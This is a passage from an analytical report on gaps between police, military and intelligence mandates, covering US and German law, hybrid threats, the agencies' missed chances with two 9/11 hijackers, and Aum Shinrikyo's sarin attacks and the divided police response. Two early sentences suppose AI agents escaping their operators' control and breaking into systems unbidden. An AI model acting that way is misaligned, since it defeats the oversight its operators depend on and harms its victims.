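# Jurisdictional gaps between police, military and intelligence agencies facing hybrid threats

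## How security work is divided among agencies

Most states divide the work of protecting people and territory among police, armed forces and intelligence services. Police investigate crimes and arrest suspects, armed forces defend the country against attack, and intelligence services gather information about hostile governments and groups, much of it in secret, to warn ministers in time. Each has a mandate, which is the set of tasks the law assigns it and the powers it may use to carry them out. A jurisdictional gap arises when a threat extends beyond one agency's mandate and no other agency's mandate covers all of it. Terrorist networks, drug cartels and foreign hackers have all benefited from such gaps, and AI agents that escape their operators' control have recently raised the same problem.

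The edges mostly follow three lines: where the threat is, what the agency wants to achieve, and who the adversary is.

The easiest line to draw between agencies is by place, with one agency watching threats abroad and another watching threats at home. This is known as the foreign–domestic divide. In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, focus on foreign threats, while the FBI, which is both the federal investigative police and the domestic intelligence service, handles threats at home. The divide reflects an old worry that a government could turn a service that reads its own citizens' letters against the opposition.

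Differences in purpose between agencies are less visible than their other differences and cause more trouble. A detective collects evidence for a trial and has to show how he obtained it, because a defence lawyer will challenge it. An intelligence officer gathers information to warn of threats. She can act on a report that is only probably true, but she has to hide where it came from, because a source named in court can no longer be used. A military commander needs to know where the enemy is in order to stop him by force. The same intercepted telephone call might be useful to all three, but using it for one purpose often makes it unusable for the others.

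Security work is also divided by type of adversary. The state responds to criminals with arrest and trial, and treats them as suspects with rights. Against a foreign state, it uses counter-espionage, expulsions and sanctions. In an armed conflict, soldiers may use lethal force against combatants without first attempting an arrest. This division depends on knowing who the adversary is. In the first hours after an explosion or a computer intrusion, nobody knows, so the first agency to start work has to act on a guess.

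### The American rules, and the German one

A posse comitatus is the body of citizens whom a sheriff calls out to help him keep order. For much of the nineteenth century, American federal marshals could call out soldiers in the same way. In 1854, amid disputes over the capture of escaped slaves, Attorney General Caleb Cushing justified this practice on the grounds that soldiers owed a marshal the same obedience as other citizens. After the Civil War, federal troops continued to enforce the law in the defeated South. By 1877, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, there was evidence that more than one Republican state government there owed its survival to the troops, and that their activities may have influenced the presidential election of 1876. The Democratic House added a ban on such use of troops to the army's funding bill, but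 the Republican Senate refused it and the session ended without the bill. The House tried again with a later funding bill, and the Senate gave way. *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*, from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants the ban tightened, says Congress wanted to keep federal soldiers from interfering as southern states built Jim Crow, their system of racial segregation.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime, with up to two years in prison, to use the armed forces "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises it. Congress added the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force to the act in December 2021, according to the notes in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, though other rules already held the Navy and Marines to the same standard. Courts find a breach when civilian officers make direct use of military investigators, when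 military involvement pervades the civilian operation, or when soldiers exercise compulsory power over citizens (roughly, give them orders).

The Posse Comitatus Act's ban on using troops to enforce the law leaves much outside its reach. The armed forces may lend the police equipment and share information with them, and the Coast Guard has police powers. National Guard units usually answer to their state governors, and the Act binds them only when the president takes them into federal service. The Brennan Center counts 26 statutes that let soldiers enforce the law in certain circumstances. The most important is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops to put down a rebellion or enforce federal law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Posse Comitatus Act probably does not apply outside the United States, although related limits on military help to the police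 appear to. Prosecutors have brought only a handful of known cases under the Act, so in practice it depends on officers choosing to obey it.

The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the army's role in law enforcement, created a gap in policing almost immediately. In 1878 the governor of New Mexico Territory asked for troops to deal with gangs that were besieging mail coaches. The soldiers restored some order, but the civil authorities reportedly relied on them so heavily that they almost stopped enforcing the law themselves. The governor then complained that the army would not help arrest lawbreakers, and the local general replied that his men could not make ordinary arrests unless there was an insurrection. The Secretary of War later partly blamed the Act for letting disorder grow until it required military intervention. Misreading the Act can also do harm. During the Los Angeles riots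 of 1992, the president took the California National Guard into federal service under the Insurrection Act, which allows troops to do police work. A mistaken belief that they could not do so may have held them back.

The line between military and police work is still in dispute. In June 2025 President Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Judge Charles Breyer found that the troops broke the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up security perimeters and traffic blockades for immigration officers (Fitzgerald, *Federal judge rules Trump's use of National Guard in L.A. was illegal*, 2025). That December the Supreme Court refused to let a similar deployment in Chicago go ahead. Its interim order described the circumstances in which the military may lawfully execute the laws as "exceptional" (*Trump v. Illinois*, 2025).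 In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the president had exceeded his authority when he took command of California's Guard (Los Angeles Times, *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard*, 2026).

A second rule keeps the CIA out of police work. President Truman's directive of January 1946, which set up the CIA's predecessor, ruled out police, law-enforcement and internal-security functions. Congress repeated the ban in the National Security Act of 26 July 1947 to reassure members who feared for civil liberties. The act, as quoted by the Rockefeller Commission, a 1975 presidential inquiry into the CIA's domestic activities, gave the agency "no police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal security functions". A CIA officer therefore cannot arrest anyone or compel a witness to hand over papers. The clause does not mention the border, but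 it still produced a divide between foreign and domestic work, because the FBI already handled internal security and most of what remained for the new agency was abroad.

In December 1974, the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in the New York Times that the CIA had broken its charter by running a large domestic operation against the movement opposing the Vietnam War and other dissidents. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the national security state* (2019) credits the story with setting the stage for the Senate inquiry that followed, the Church Committee of 1975–76. The committee also found that the NSA had swept up Americans' communications. Senator Walter Mondale, in a remark quoted by PBS, feared that a future president could use the NSA "to chill and interrupt political dissent".

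Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 25 October 1978. It required officials to apply to a new secret court, staffed at first by seven federal district judges, before carrying out surveillance inside the country for intelligence purposes. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* says the application had to specify that the target was a foreign power or its agent and, for an American citizen, some possible involvement in a crime. An ordinary criminal wiretap needs a stronger showing that the target has committed an offence. The government could therefore tap the same telephone line under either a criminal or an intelligence warrant, and the intelligence warrant was sometimes easier to get. Safeguards kept criminal investigators from using intelligence warrants to get around an ordinary judge's refusal, according to a New York Times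 passage reproduced on the website of the EFF, a digital-rights group. Those safeguards later became a stricter separation between intelligence officers and criminal investigators, known as the "wall", which Congress eased in 2001.

Germany separates domestic intelligence from policing, whereas in the United States the FBI does both. The Gestapo had combined the two, and in April 1949 the Allied military governors allowed the future federal government an agency to collect information on subversion only if it had no police authority. The Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, founded in 1950, still works under that condition. It monitors extremists and foreign spies within Germany, but it cannot arrest or search anyone or order the police to do so on its behalf, and it may not be part of a police agency. In 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court held that intelligence services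 and police may exchange personal data for operational use only in exceptional cases. An intelligence officer who learns of a danger may therefore have no power to stop it and face legal limits on telling the police.

### Why governments keep the lines

Legislators drew most of the lines between agencies on purpose, usually after somebody had abused the combined power, and they accepted that a few threats would be harder to catch as a result. Other gaps are mistakes. The German rule separating police from intelligence services is the clearest case of a deliberate line, because its drafters had seen what a political police force with its own intelligence service could do. Training also matters, because an army that prepares to destroy an enemy does not make a good police force. Scholars of bureaucracy have other theories about why agencies leave gaps open, but the fear of concentrated power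 explains much of the pattern.

There is disagreement about how much harm the legal line between police and military work should be allowed to cause. In *Trump v. Illinois*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried about its reach. He imagined a mob about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the local police outnumbered and regular troops too far away to arrive in time. On the majority's reading, he wrote, the president presumably could not call up the National Guard under the statute at issue. The example illustrates a gap well, but the gap is narrower than it first appears because, as Kavanaugh noted, the order did not affect the Insurrection Act or the president's claimed power to protect federal property with regular troops. The Congressional Research Service warns that a rule that is too strict may leave a rebellion unchecked, while exceptions that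 are too generous may lead to soldiers shooting civilians, as in Boston in 1770 and at Kent State University in 1970.

A gap in the law proves little by itself. It matters whether anyone considered the drawbacks when setting the legal boundary, and whether the threat has changed since. The rules of 1878, 1947 and 1978 are all based on the assumption that an investigator can tell fairly early whether a matter is foreign or domestic, criminal or military.

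### Hybrid threats

Some adversaries deliberately make that assumption fail. The European Commission's *Joint Framework on countering hybrid threats* (2016) defines a hybrid threat as a mixture of coercive and subversive, conventional and unconventional activity that states or other actors can coordinate to achieve specific objectives "while remaining below the threshold of formally declared warfare". The Commission adds that such actors usually try to create ambiguity because it slows decisions. The Council of the EU's *Hybrid threats*, last reviewed in March 2026, includes malign intent in its description. Both institutions leave the main responsibility for responding with the member states, so the response depends largely on national agencies and how they divide the work.

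*EU response to hybrid threats*, a European Parliament briefing (Tóthová and Engel, 2026), lists an arson attack on an IKEA store in Vilnius among the incidents publicly linked to Russian actors. Three agencies could each correctly treat such an attack as their concern: the local police as arson, a counter-espionage service as a possible foreign operation, and a defence ministry as another test of how quickly the country reacts. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre on Europe, describes hybrid threats as blurring the line between internal and external security.

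This report uses the term "hybrid threat" more widely, to mean hostile activity that mixes criminal, covert and military means, or stays below the level of armed attack, so that it fits no single agency's mandate. Whether an activity qualifies depends on how the defender has organised its agencies, regardless of the attacker's strategy. A cartel that wants only money can therefore count. So can a break-in by an AI agent that nobody instructed, which is hostile in its effect on the victim but would fit poorly under a definition that requires malign intent. The drawback of this wider usage is that readers can no longer infer much from the word "hybrid" about who is attacking or why.

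### Four ways ownership can fail

Here, an agency owns a threat when it has both the duty and the power to deal with it. Ownership can fail in four ways. The labels for these failures are this report's own, and the examples are invented.

- *Unassigned*: no agency has both the duty and the power. The police may board boats only in the harbour and the navy only beyond twelve miles, so a smuggler unloads at six.
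- *Divided*: several agencies each hold a part and none holds the whole. Customs has a poisoner's invoice, the police have his fingerprints and the intelligence service has his letters, all in separate files.
- *Contested*: several agencies claim the threat and work at cross purposes. Detectives arrest a courier on Monday whom the intelligence service had hoped to follow until Friday.
- *Mismatched owner*: one agency plainly owns the threat but can meet it only with a tool too narrow for it. A prosecutor has sole charge of a gang whose leaders live in a country that extradites nobody, and all she can do is indict them.

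Real cases fit these categories less neatly. A threat can start out unassigned and become contested once it attracts money and attention, or look contested in the capital while officers in the field find that no agency will respond. The categories are useful mainly because they suggest remedies. Sharing files may help with a divided threat, but it does not help a prosecutor who already knows where a gang is.

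## Al-Qaeda and the foreign–domestic divide before September 2001

Al-Qaeda is an Islamist militant network that Osama bin Laden founded in 1988 and later ran from Afghanistan. On 11 September 2001 nineteen of its men hijacked four American airliners, flew two of them into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, and killed nearly 3,000 people. The CIA had known about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, since early 2000. The 9/11 Commission (2004), which Congress set up to investigate the attacks, reconstructed their case from the agencies' cables and e-mails, so readers can trace who knew what at each step and why the information went no further.

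### Lost in Bangkok

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. They showed that several men planned to meet in Kuala Lumpur in early January, and they included three first names: Nawaf, Salem and Khalid. The NSA's own database held enough to suggest that Nawaf was Nawaf al-Hazmi, and the State Department had a record of the American visa it had issued him in Jeddah, but nobody checked either source. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) explains that NSA officials thought their job was to supply intelligence to other agencies, and that they waited for a request.

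The CIA did better with Khalid. Its officers identified him as Khalid al-Mihdhar, tracked him from Yemen to Kuala Lumpur, and learned that he too held an American visa. Then the group flew to Bangkok, and the alert reached officials there too late for them to follow the men. On 12 January the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing. On 14 January, a day after officials in Bangkok had reported losing the men, he told his superiors that officials were still tracking them. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on 15 January.

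The CIA could not have arrested them there, because the 1947 act gave it no police powers. It could have asked the State Department to put Mihdhar on the watchlist that consular officers and border inspectors used, and told the FBI, which had the power to follow him inside the country, but it did neither. When the Commission asked whose job this had been, James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, answered that everyone involved shared the responsibility and that officers in the field had the lead. The head of the al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his place to direct what the others did. In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) also points to habit. During the Cold War the CIA had little need to keep foreign terrorists out of the United States, so it never trained its officers to watchlist them. One CIA employee told congressional investigators that watchlisting was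 "not incumbent" even on the unit devoted to bin Laden.

In early March 2000 a cable from Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened it and did nothing, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone told the FBI. The desk officer who had handled the Kuala Lumpur meeting had moved on to other work, because CIA desk officers, unlike FBI agents, did not follow a case from beginning to end. A CIA official later compared the CIA's approach to a zone defence and the FBI's to man-to-man marking, and Hazmi had left the area the CIA was guarding.

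In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen, killing 17 of its crew, and the FBI opened a criminal case. In January 2001 a joint FBI–CIA informant said he was 90 per cent sure that a photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, a senior al-Qaeda man who had helped direct the bombing. If he was right, Mihdhar had met one of the people behind the attack. The informant spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer who questioned him usually did not translate for the FBI agent beside him, though the two were friends. The CIA recorded the identification in an internal report that FBI investigators did not receive. Two senior CIA officials later testified that the FBI had known of it from the start, but the Commission concluded from the documents that it had not.

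By May 2001 warnings of an attack were arriving almost daily. A CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", went back to the old cables and read that Mihdhar had a US visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Governments often exchange staff to bridge divides between agencies, and John had information the FBI lacked. But he was thinking about where al-Qaeda might strike in South-East Asia, and he did not mention the American connection to his FBI counterpart.

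### The wall

The FBI was also divided internally between agents who gathered intelligence and agents who built criminal cases. Courts had read the 1978 surveillance law as allowing a search only if its "primary purpose" was to obtain foreign intelligence. The Justice Department concluded that prosecutors could learn what the surveillance had found but could not direct it, and for years the department managed this restriction informally.

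The 1994 espionage prosecution of Aldrich Ames ended this informal approach. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors so often that officials feared a judge would rule the intelligence warrants improper and Ames would escape conviction. In July 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued written procedures. They required the FBI to share intelligence with prosecutors and regulated how it did so, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves*. The procedures did not restrict what FBI agents could tell each other.

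In practice officials made the rules much stricter. The Justice Department office that took warrant requests to the secret surveillance court made itself the only channel to prosecutors, though the procedures had not given it that role. It threatened to stop presenting the FBI's requests if it could not control the flow of information. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could stop their careers. Agents came to believe that they could not share anything from intelligence surveillance with criminal investigators, even on the same squad. Later they came to believe that they could not share any intelligence, including CIA and NSA reports unrelated to the 1978 law. The NSA began marking its bin Laden reports with a warning that criminal investigators could see them only with permission. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that information was not getting through.

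Agents' incentives help explain why the misreading lasted. Sharing too much information could damage an agent's career and jeopardize a prosecution, and no one could see at the time any risk in sharing too little.

In November 2002 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, hearing its first appeal, ruled that the 1978 law had never required the separation. In the court's view, Congress had always let the government use surveillance under that law to collect evidence for prosecuting spies and terrorists. Reno's lawyers had some basis for their reading, since other federal courts had applied the primary-purpose test for years. But the restriction that shaped the hunt for two hijackers rested partly on a doubtful reading of the law and partly on a misreading of the department's own procedures.

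### The search in August 2001

On 11 June 2001 a small group from Washington met the New York FBI agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. An FBI analyst, "Jane", showed them three photographs from the Kuala Lumpur meeting and asked whether they recognised one of their suspects. The agents asked who the people in them were and why anyone had followed them. Jane had found NSA reports about the Kuala Lumpur meeting, but she did not share them because they carried the warning about criminal investigators. The reports linked Mihdhar to the suspected facility in the Middle East, which the same agents would have recognised from their investigation of al-Qaeda's 1998 attacks on two American embassies in Africa.

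A CIA analyst at the meeting, "Dave", knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. No one asked him, and he did not volunteer the information. He said afterwards that he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar had left California for Yemen a year earlier. Two days after the meeting, the State Department gave him a new visa, and he flew to New York on 4 July.

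John had asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit, to reread the Kuala Lumpur papers in her free time. On 21 August she found the March 2000 cable about Hazmi and immediately saw what it meant. The next day the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Both men were on the watchlist by 24 August, but it was of little use against people already in the country.

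Only the FBI could look for them now. On 28 August Jane sent its New York office a request marked "routine", which gave the office 30 days. One of the *Cole* investigators read it and wanted to join the search. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* (2004) recounts that Jane told him that the wall barred him because he was a criminal agent and that he had to destroy his copy. He asked for a legal opinion, and when she reported that the FBI's national security lawyers agreed with her, he replied that "someday someone will die".

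Jane appears to have misunderstood the rules. The FBI wanted Mihdhar for his possible connection to the *Cole* bombing, so the investigator could have searched for him under his existing criminal case. The NSA had also cleared its information for the investigator to use. The search went instead to a single intelligence agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The agent checked New York records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles.

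Some FBI witnesses told the 9/11 Commission that finding Mihdhar would have changed nothing, because agents could only have followed him onto the plane. The Commission disagreed, because officers could have held Mihdhar and Hazmi for immigration violations or as material witnesses in the *Cole* case, and detention alone might have derailed the plot. Although the two men had lived in the United States under their real names, the Commission thought that finding them would have taken luck as well as skill, even if a proper search had started on 23 August.

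The wall explains part of what happened at the June meeting and most of the failures of the last two weeks, but not why the CIA withheld information about the visa for nineteen months. Reno's procedures applied to the Justice Department and did not stop a CIA officer from submitting a watchlist request.

### Watching in the wrong directions

Beyond the case of these two men, the 9/11 Commission found that foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks on American interests overseas, while domestic agencies were waiting for signs of terrorists already settled in the country. The hijackers were foreigners who came from abroad to attack targets in the United States, and the Commission wrote that "[n]o one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets."

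The government's response to the warnings of summer 2001 followed the same division. Overseas, the State Department closed its embassy in Yemen and the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain. At home, officials from the immigration service, the aviation regulator, the Coast Guard and other agencies attended a White House briefing on 5 July and came away believing that they could not send warnings to their field offices. The immigration representative asked for a summary to pass on but never received one. Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told the Commission that he and his superior, Condoleezza Rice, did not think it was their job to coordinate domestic agencies. The imbalance was partly reasonable, because nearly all the specific warnings concerned places abroad. But the domestic agencies had no plan for such threats and no instructions to write one, unlike the agencies working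 overseas, which had practised responses.

The case of Zacarias Moussaoui shows how the divide between the CIA and the FBI could hinder an investigation even when both agencies knew about it. Moussaoui, a Frenchman with little knowledge of flying, had paid for time on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota. Immigration officers arrested him in August 2001 for overstaying his visa. The local FBI agents wanted to search his laptop but doubted they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant, and headquarters said they could not tie him to a "foreign power", as an intelligence warrant required. On 23 August George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, received a briefing entitled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as an FBI case and discussed it with neither the White House nor the FBI. The FBI's acting director did not learn of the arrest until 11 September.

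Earlier success had also misled people. In February 1993 Islamist extremists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center and killed six people. The FBI caught one of them within days, when he returned to the rental office for the $400 deposit on the truck, and prosecutors later convicted the leaders. The 9/11 Commission calls the investigation superb but thinks it also did harm. A trial has to prove the defendants' guilt, and prosecutors could not present all their evidence pointing to other plotters and a training camp on the Afghan border. The public took the convictions to mean that the matter was closed, and most people remembered the man who wanted his deposit back rather than the bomber's hope of killing 250,000 people.

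The FBI had taken the lead on terrorism because successive governments asked it to, but it was poorly suited to the task because its main tool was the indictment, which did little to a network based in Afghanistan. The CIA led abroad, but Pavitt thought a serious campaign against an enemy of this size was the armed forces' job. The Pentagon never received the mission of destroying al-Qaeda's Afghan base, and its most senior general did not want to fire expensive missiles at cheap training camps.

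Concern about a future trial also hindered a military response to the *Cole* bombing. President Clinton told the Commission that he would not start a war on the basis of the CIA's "preliminary judgment" that al-Qaeda had supported the attack. According to a CIA official, analysts had chosen the word "preliminary" so that defence lawyers could not later use a firmer statement in court. Tenet was surprised to hear that the White House had been waiting for his conclusion. Neither Clinton nor President Bush retaliated before September 2001.

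Air defence was also directed at threats from abroad. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had considered that hijacked aircraft might be used as weapons, but its exercises assumed that the planes would come from overseas and leave time to send up fighters. All four aircraft hijacked on 11 September took off from American airports. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said that they could send up fighters but would need the president's permission to engage and had no procedure for getting it, a problem the exercise left unresolved.

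### Organisation or attention?

Zegart counts 11 missed opportunities at the CIA and 12 at the FBI. She blames the organisations and disputes the common view that individuals were at fault. In her view, three weaknesses had kept the agencies from adapting to the end of the Cold War: cultures that resisted new tasks and technology, promotion systems that rewarded the wrong work, and a structure in which no one could match resources to priorities across agencies. The FBI made terrorism a top priority in 1998, yet only 6 per cent of its staff were working on it in September 2001. Zegart also found 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies in unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001. The agencies had fully carried out 35 of them and had taken no action on 268.

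Soon after the attacks, the political scientist Richard Betts wrote that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures. Zegart replies that the American agencies were nowhere near the best. Betts's point still limits what a count of missed opportunities can prove, because whoever does the counting already knows which names mattered. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that there were tens of thousands of terrorist warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands. To judge the agencies fairly, one would need to know how many other travellers looked as suspicious as Mihdhar in January 2000 and turned out to be harmless. The totals also depend on how opportunities are counted. The Commission lists ten for both agencies together, while Zegart lists 23.

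Betts's argument applies better to Moussaoui, whose importance was hard to see in August 2001, than to Mihdhar. CIA officers already thought Mihdhar was dangerous enough to follow across Asia, but they then did not take the simple step of putting him on a watchlist.

Another explanation that competes with Zegart's is that the agencies could have cooperated if their leaders had cared enough. The Commission gives this more weight than she does. It concluded that the threat "had not yet become compelling" to either president, and it named failures of imagination and policy as well as management. The last weeks of 1999 are close to a test of this explanation, because the agencies, the laws and the wall were the same as in 2001.

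On 30 November 1999 Jordanian intelligence intercepted a call that led to the arrest of 16 people, two of them American citizens, who were planning to bomb tourist sites over the new year. On 14 December a customs inspector in Washington State stopped Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian who had trained in Afghanistan, with explosives in the boot of his car. He had meant to bomb Los Angeles airport. For the next few weeks the American agencies shared information as they never had before. The FBI requested a record number of intelligence wiretaps, its director briefed other agencies in person, and warnings reached local police and airport managers who did not normally see them. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser at the time, told the 9/11 Commission that FBI officials found it hard to withhold information in front of cabinet members. Afterwards the FBI went back to withholding written reports,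 on the grounds that a grand jury might need the information.

The agencies could therefore overcome the structural barriers between them when the president's most senior advisers met constantly and the newspapers covered the threat heavily. This counts against the claim that organisation alone decided the outcome. It is weaker evidence that better cooperation stops attacks. The Jordanians broke up the plot in Jordan themselves. The inspector who referred Ressam for a search credited her training and experience, and the Commission thought the national alert had played no part. A third plot, to blow up an American warship in Yemen on 3 January, failed because the attackers overloaded their boat and it sank.

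The cooperation achieved during the alert did not carry over to the next case. Mihdhar reached Kuala Lumpur on 5 January 2000, when the alert was still recent, and the CIA lost him within days. The head of the al-Qaeda unit suggested that his staff may have let up after weeks of tension and long hours. Cooperation that depends on ministers meeting every day wears people out. Much of Zegart's argument therefore still holds, because someone must also be responsible for a case when there is no alert.

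### What the reforms changed

Congress and the Pentagon had made three large changes before the Commission reported. The Patriot Act of October 2001 allowed an intelligence warrant when foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the surveillance and expressly let intelligence officers consult criminal investigators. In October 2002 the Pentagon opened Northern Command, a military headquarters for defending the United States itself. The following month Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which took over border control, customs and airport security.

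The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* argues that talk of "connecting the dots" described only symptoms. In every missed opportunity, it says, no one was firmly in charge of the case, with the authority to draw on any agency's information and assign work at home and abroad. The Commission proposed a National Counterterrorism Center to do this and a national intelligence director to oversee all the intelligence agencies. In its example, a repeat of the Kuala Lumpur case, the centre would identify the traveller, then ask the CIA to follow him overseas, DHS to watch the border and the FBI to take over inside the country. The agencies would keep command of their own people. The Commission admitted that the centre might concentrate too much power in one place, the same fear that had produced the foreign–domestic divide. Congress established both the centre and a Director of National Intelligence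 by law in December 2004, but left the large military intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon.

Five years later, agencies missed a very similar case. On Christmas Day 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, boarded a flight to Detroit with a valid American visa and a bomb supplied by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria the month before, and the warning had reached the counterterrorism centre's database, but nobody put him on the no-fly list. The bomb failed to go off properly and passengers overpowered him. In 2010 the Senate Intelligence Committee's review identified 14 points of failure and concluded that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats. Agencies now shared information far better than in 2000, but they still had no reliable way to decide which of them was responsible for a case.

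Al-Qaeda has not managed another attack in the United States on the scale of 2001. The reforms probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because a war against the network's leaders, reinforced cockpit doors and stricter visa checks came in the same years.

The director's office has since shrunk. Tulsi Gabbard, then its head, announced in August 2025 that she would cut it by more than 40 per cent. The government's counterterrorism strategy for 2026 ranks al-Qaeda and Islamic State second, behind the drug cartels of the Western Hemisphere.

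## Aum Shinrikyo in Japan and abroad

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, started it as a yoga circle in 1984, and in 1989 it became a religious corporation, a registered body with its own legal rights. In the al-Qaeda case, information had failed to pass between foreign and domestic agencies. Aum committed nearly all its crimes inside Japan, where the police clearly had the duty to stop it, but Japan has 47 prefectural police forces, and several of them each had part of the case.

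Japan's police were centralised until the American occupation. The police law of 1947 broke them up to make policing more democratic, according to *警察【警察事務概要】*, a briefing paper on police organisation. A law of 1954 then gave each prefecture its own force, with the National Police Agency (NPA) above them. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan, in *国家公安委員会の組織と任務* (2001), lists the national tasks as training, communications, forensic science, statistics, equipment and coordination. The NPA could tell prefectural forces to work together, but it had no detectives of its own.

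Religious status gave Aum no immunity from criminal law. In October 1990 police searched its sites and arrested followers for breaking land-use rules, according to a police overview on the website of Japan's Ministry of Justice. The same overview describes the group as arming itself under cover of its religious status. Japanese specialists told investigators for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) that Aum regularly abducted former members and opponents from the street without police interference. They said this convinced Aum's leaders that nobody would touch them.

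### A weapons programme with frequent accidents

Asahara ordered senior members to develop sarin in 1993. Aum had organised itself like a government, with "ministers" for science, health, construction and intelligence, and a chemical squad that produced the sarin. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied how the group developed its weapons and where it had difficulty. They interviewed former leaders, some of them on death row, according to NTI, an American organisation that works against the spread of such weapons.

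Aum's biological programme failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the contrast with its chemical programme in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), saying that growing bacteria takes practical skill learned in the laboratory, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's money and scientific qualifications did not make up for its lack of that experience.

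Chemical attacks went wrong too. In March 1994 Aum tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group, but the sprayer on its van malfunctioned and contaminated the people operating it, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Neighbours noticed other mishaps. In June 1993 about 100 people in eastern Tokyo complained of fumes from a building linked to the group. Members later told investigators that they had been releasing anthrax. Local police who received such a complaint knew only of a bad smell, and no one was yet collecting complaints from different prefectures.

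### What each police force knew

Parents of recruits began complaining to the police in 1989 that Aum was kidnapping and assaulting people. That year, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the group's opponents, his wife and their one-year-old son. The Kanagawa Prefectural Police's *オウム真理教について* dates the murders to 4 November. The Kanagawa force, south-west of Tokyo, treated the case as a disappearance. An Aum follower gave police a tip, but they found the bodies only after members confessed in 1995.

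On 27 June 1994 Aum members sprayed sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, Nagano Prefecture, near the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. The attack killed seven people at the time, and the official toll is now eight. Counts of the injured range from about 140 to more than 600. Nagano police focused on a local resident who kept chemicals at home, although nothing he had could have produced the attack's effects.

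Two weeks later, strong-smelling fumes spread from Aum's compound at Kamikuishiki, in Yamanashi Prefecture, and reportedly killed nearby plants. Police went to the gate but dropped the matter after Aum refused to let them in.

By August the evidence against Aum was much stronger, but it was divided among police forces. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* reviews a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who ran the NPA's criminal affairs bureau at the time. In his account, Nagano police had learned that a judge hearing a case about Aum was among the injured, and that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. Kanagawa police, who were still looking for the Sakamotos, had found a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter printed before the Matsumoto attack. It was also Kanagawa police who told the NPA in late September about the dead plants in Yamanashi.

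The NPA did connect this evidence. On 7 October it ordered the Nagano and Yamanashi forces to collect soil near the compound, and on 16 November its laboratory reported finding a residue that sarin leaves when it breaks down. From then on, the most senior detectives in Japan knew that a group already linked to a disappearance had probably handled a nerve agent.

### Four months without a raid

Nine days after the soil result, Kakimi's bureau drafted a plan for 600 investigators to search Aum's sites within two to three months. The legal grounds were two cases of unlawful confinement, one involving a former nurse in Yamanashi and the other an innkeeper in the southern prefecture of Miyazaki. The Asahi Shimbun, in *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), reports that Kakimi, the NPA's head and other officials discussed the plan for an hour on 15 December.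 They decided a search was premature because they did not yet understand the details.

On 1 January 1995 the Yomiuri newspaper published the soil finding on its front page. The Kobe earthquake in mid-January delayed the raid again, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. In late February the bureau chose early March for the raid and raised the number of investigators to about 3,000.

Only the Tokyo Metropolitan Police had the people and equipment for an operation of that size, but they had no Aum case in the capital to act on. On 28 February, Aum members kidnapped Kiyoshi Kariya, a manager at a Tokyo notary's office, who died while they held him. The kidnapping brought the Tokyo force in and supplied the offence for the search warrant. On 17 March the NPA and the Tokyo police effectively agreed to search on 22 March, but Tokyo wanted to search its own sites early, while the NPA wanted to search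 every site at once, including the compound. A meeting on 19 March did not settle this, and Kakimi expected to finish the plans the next day.

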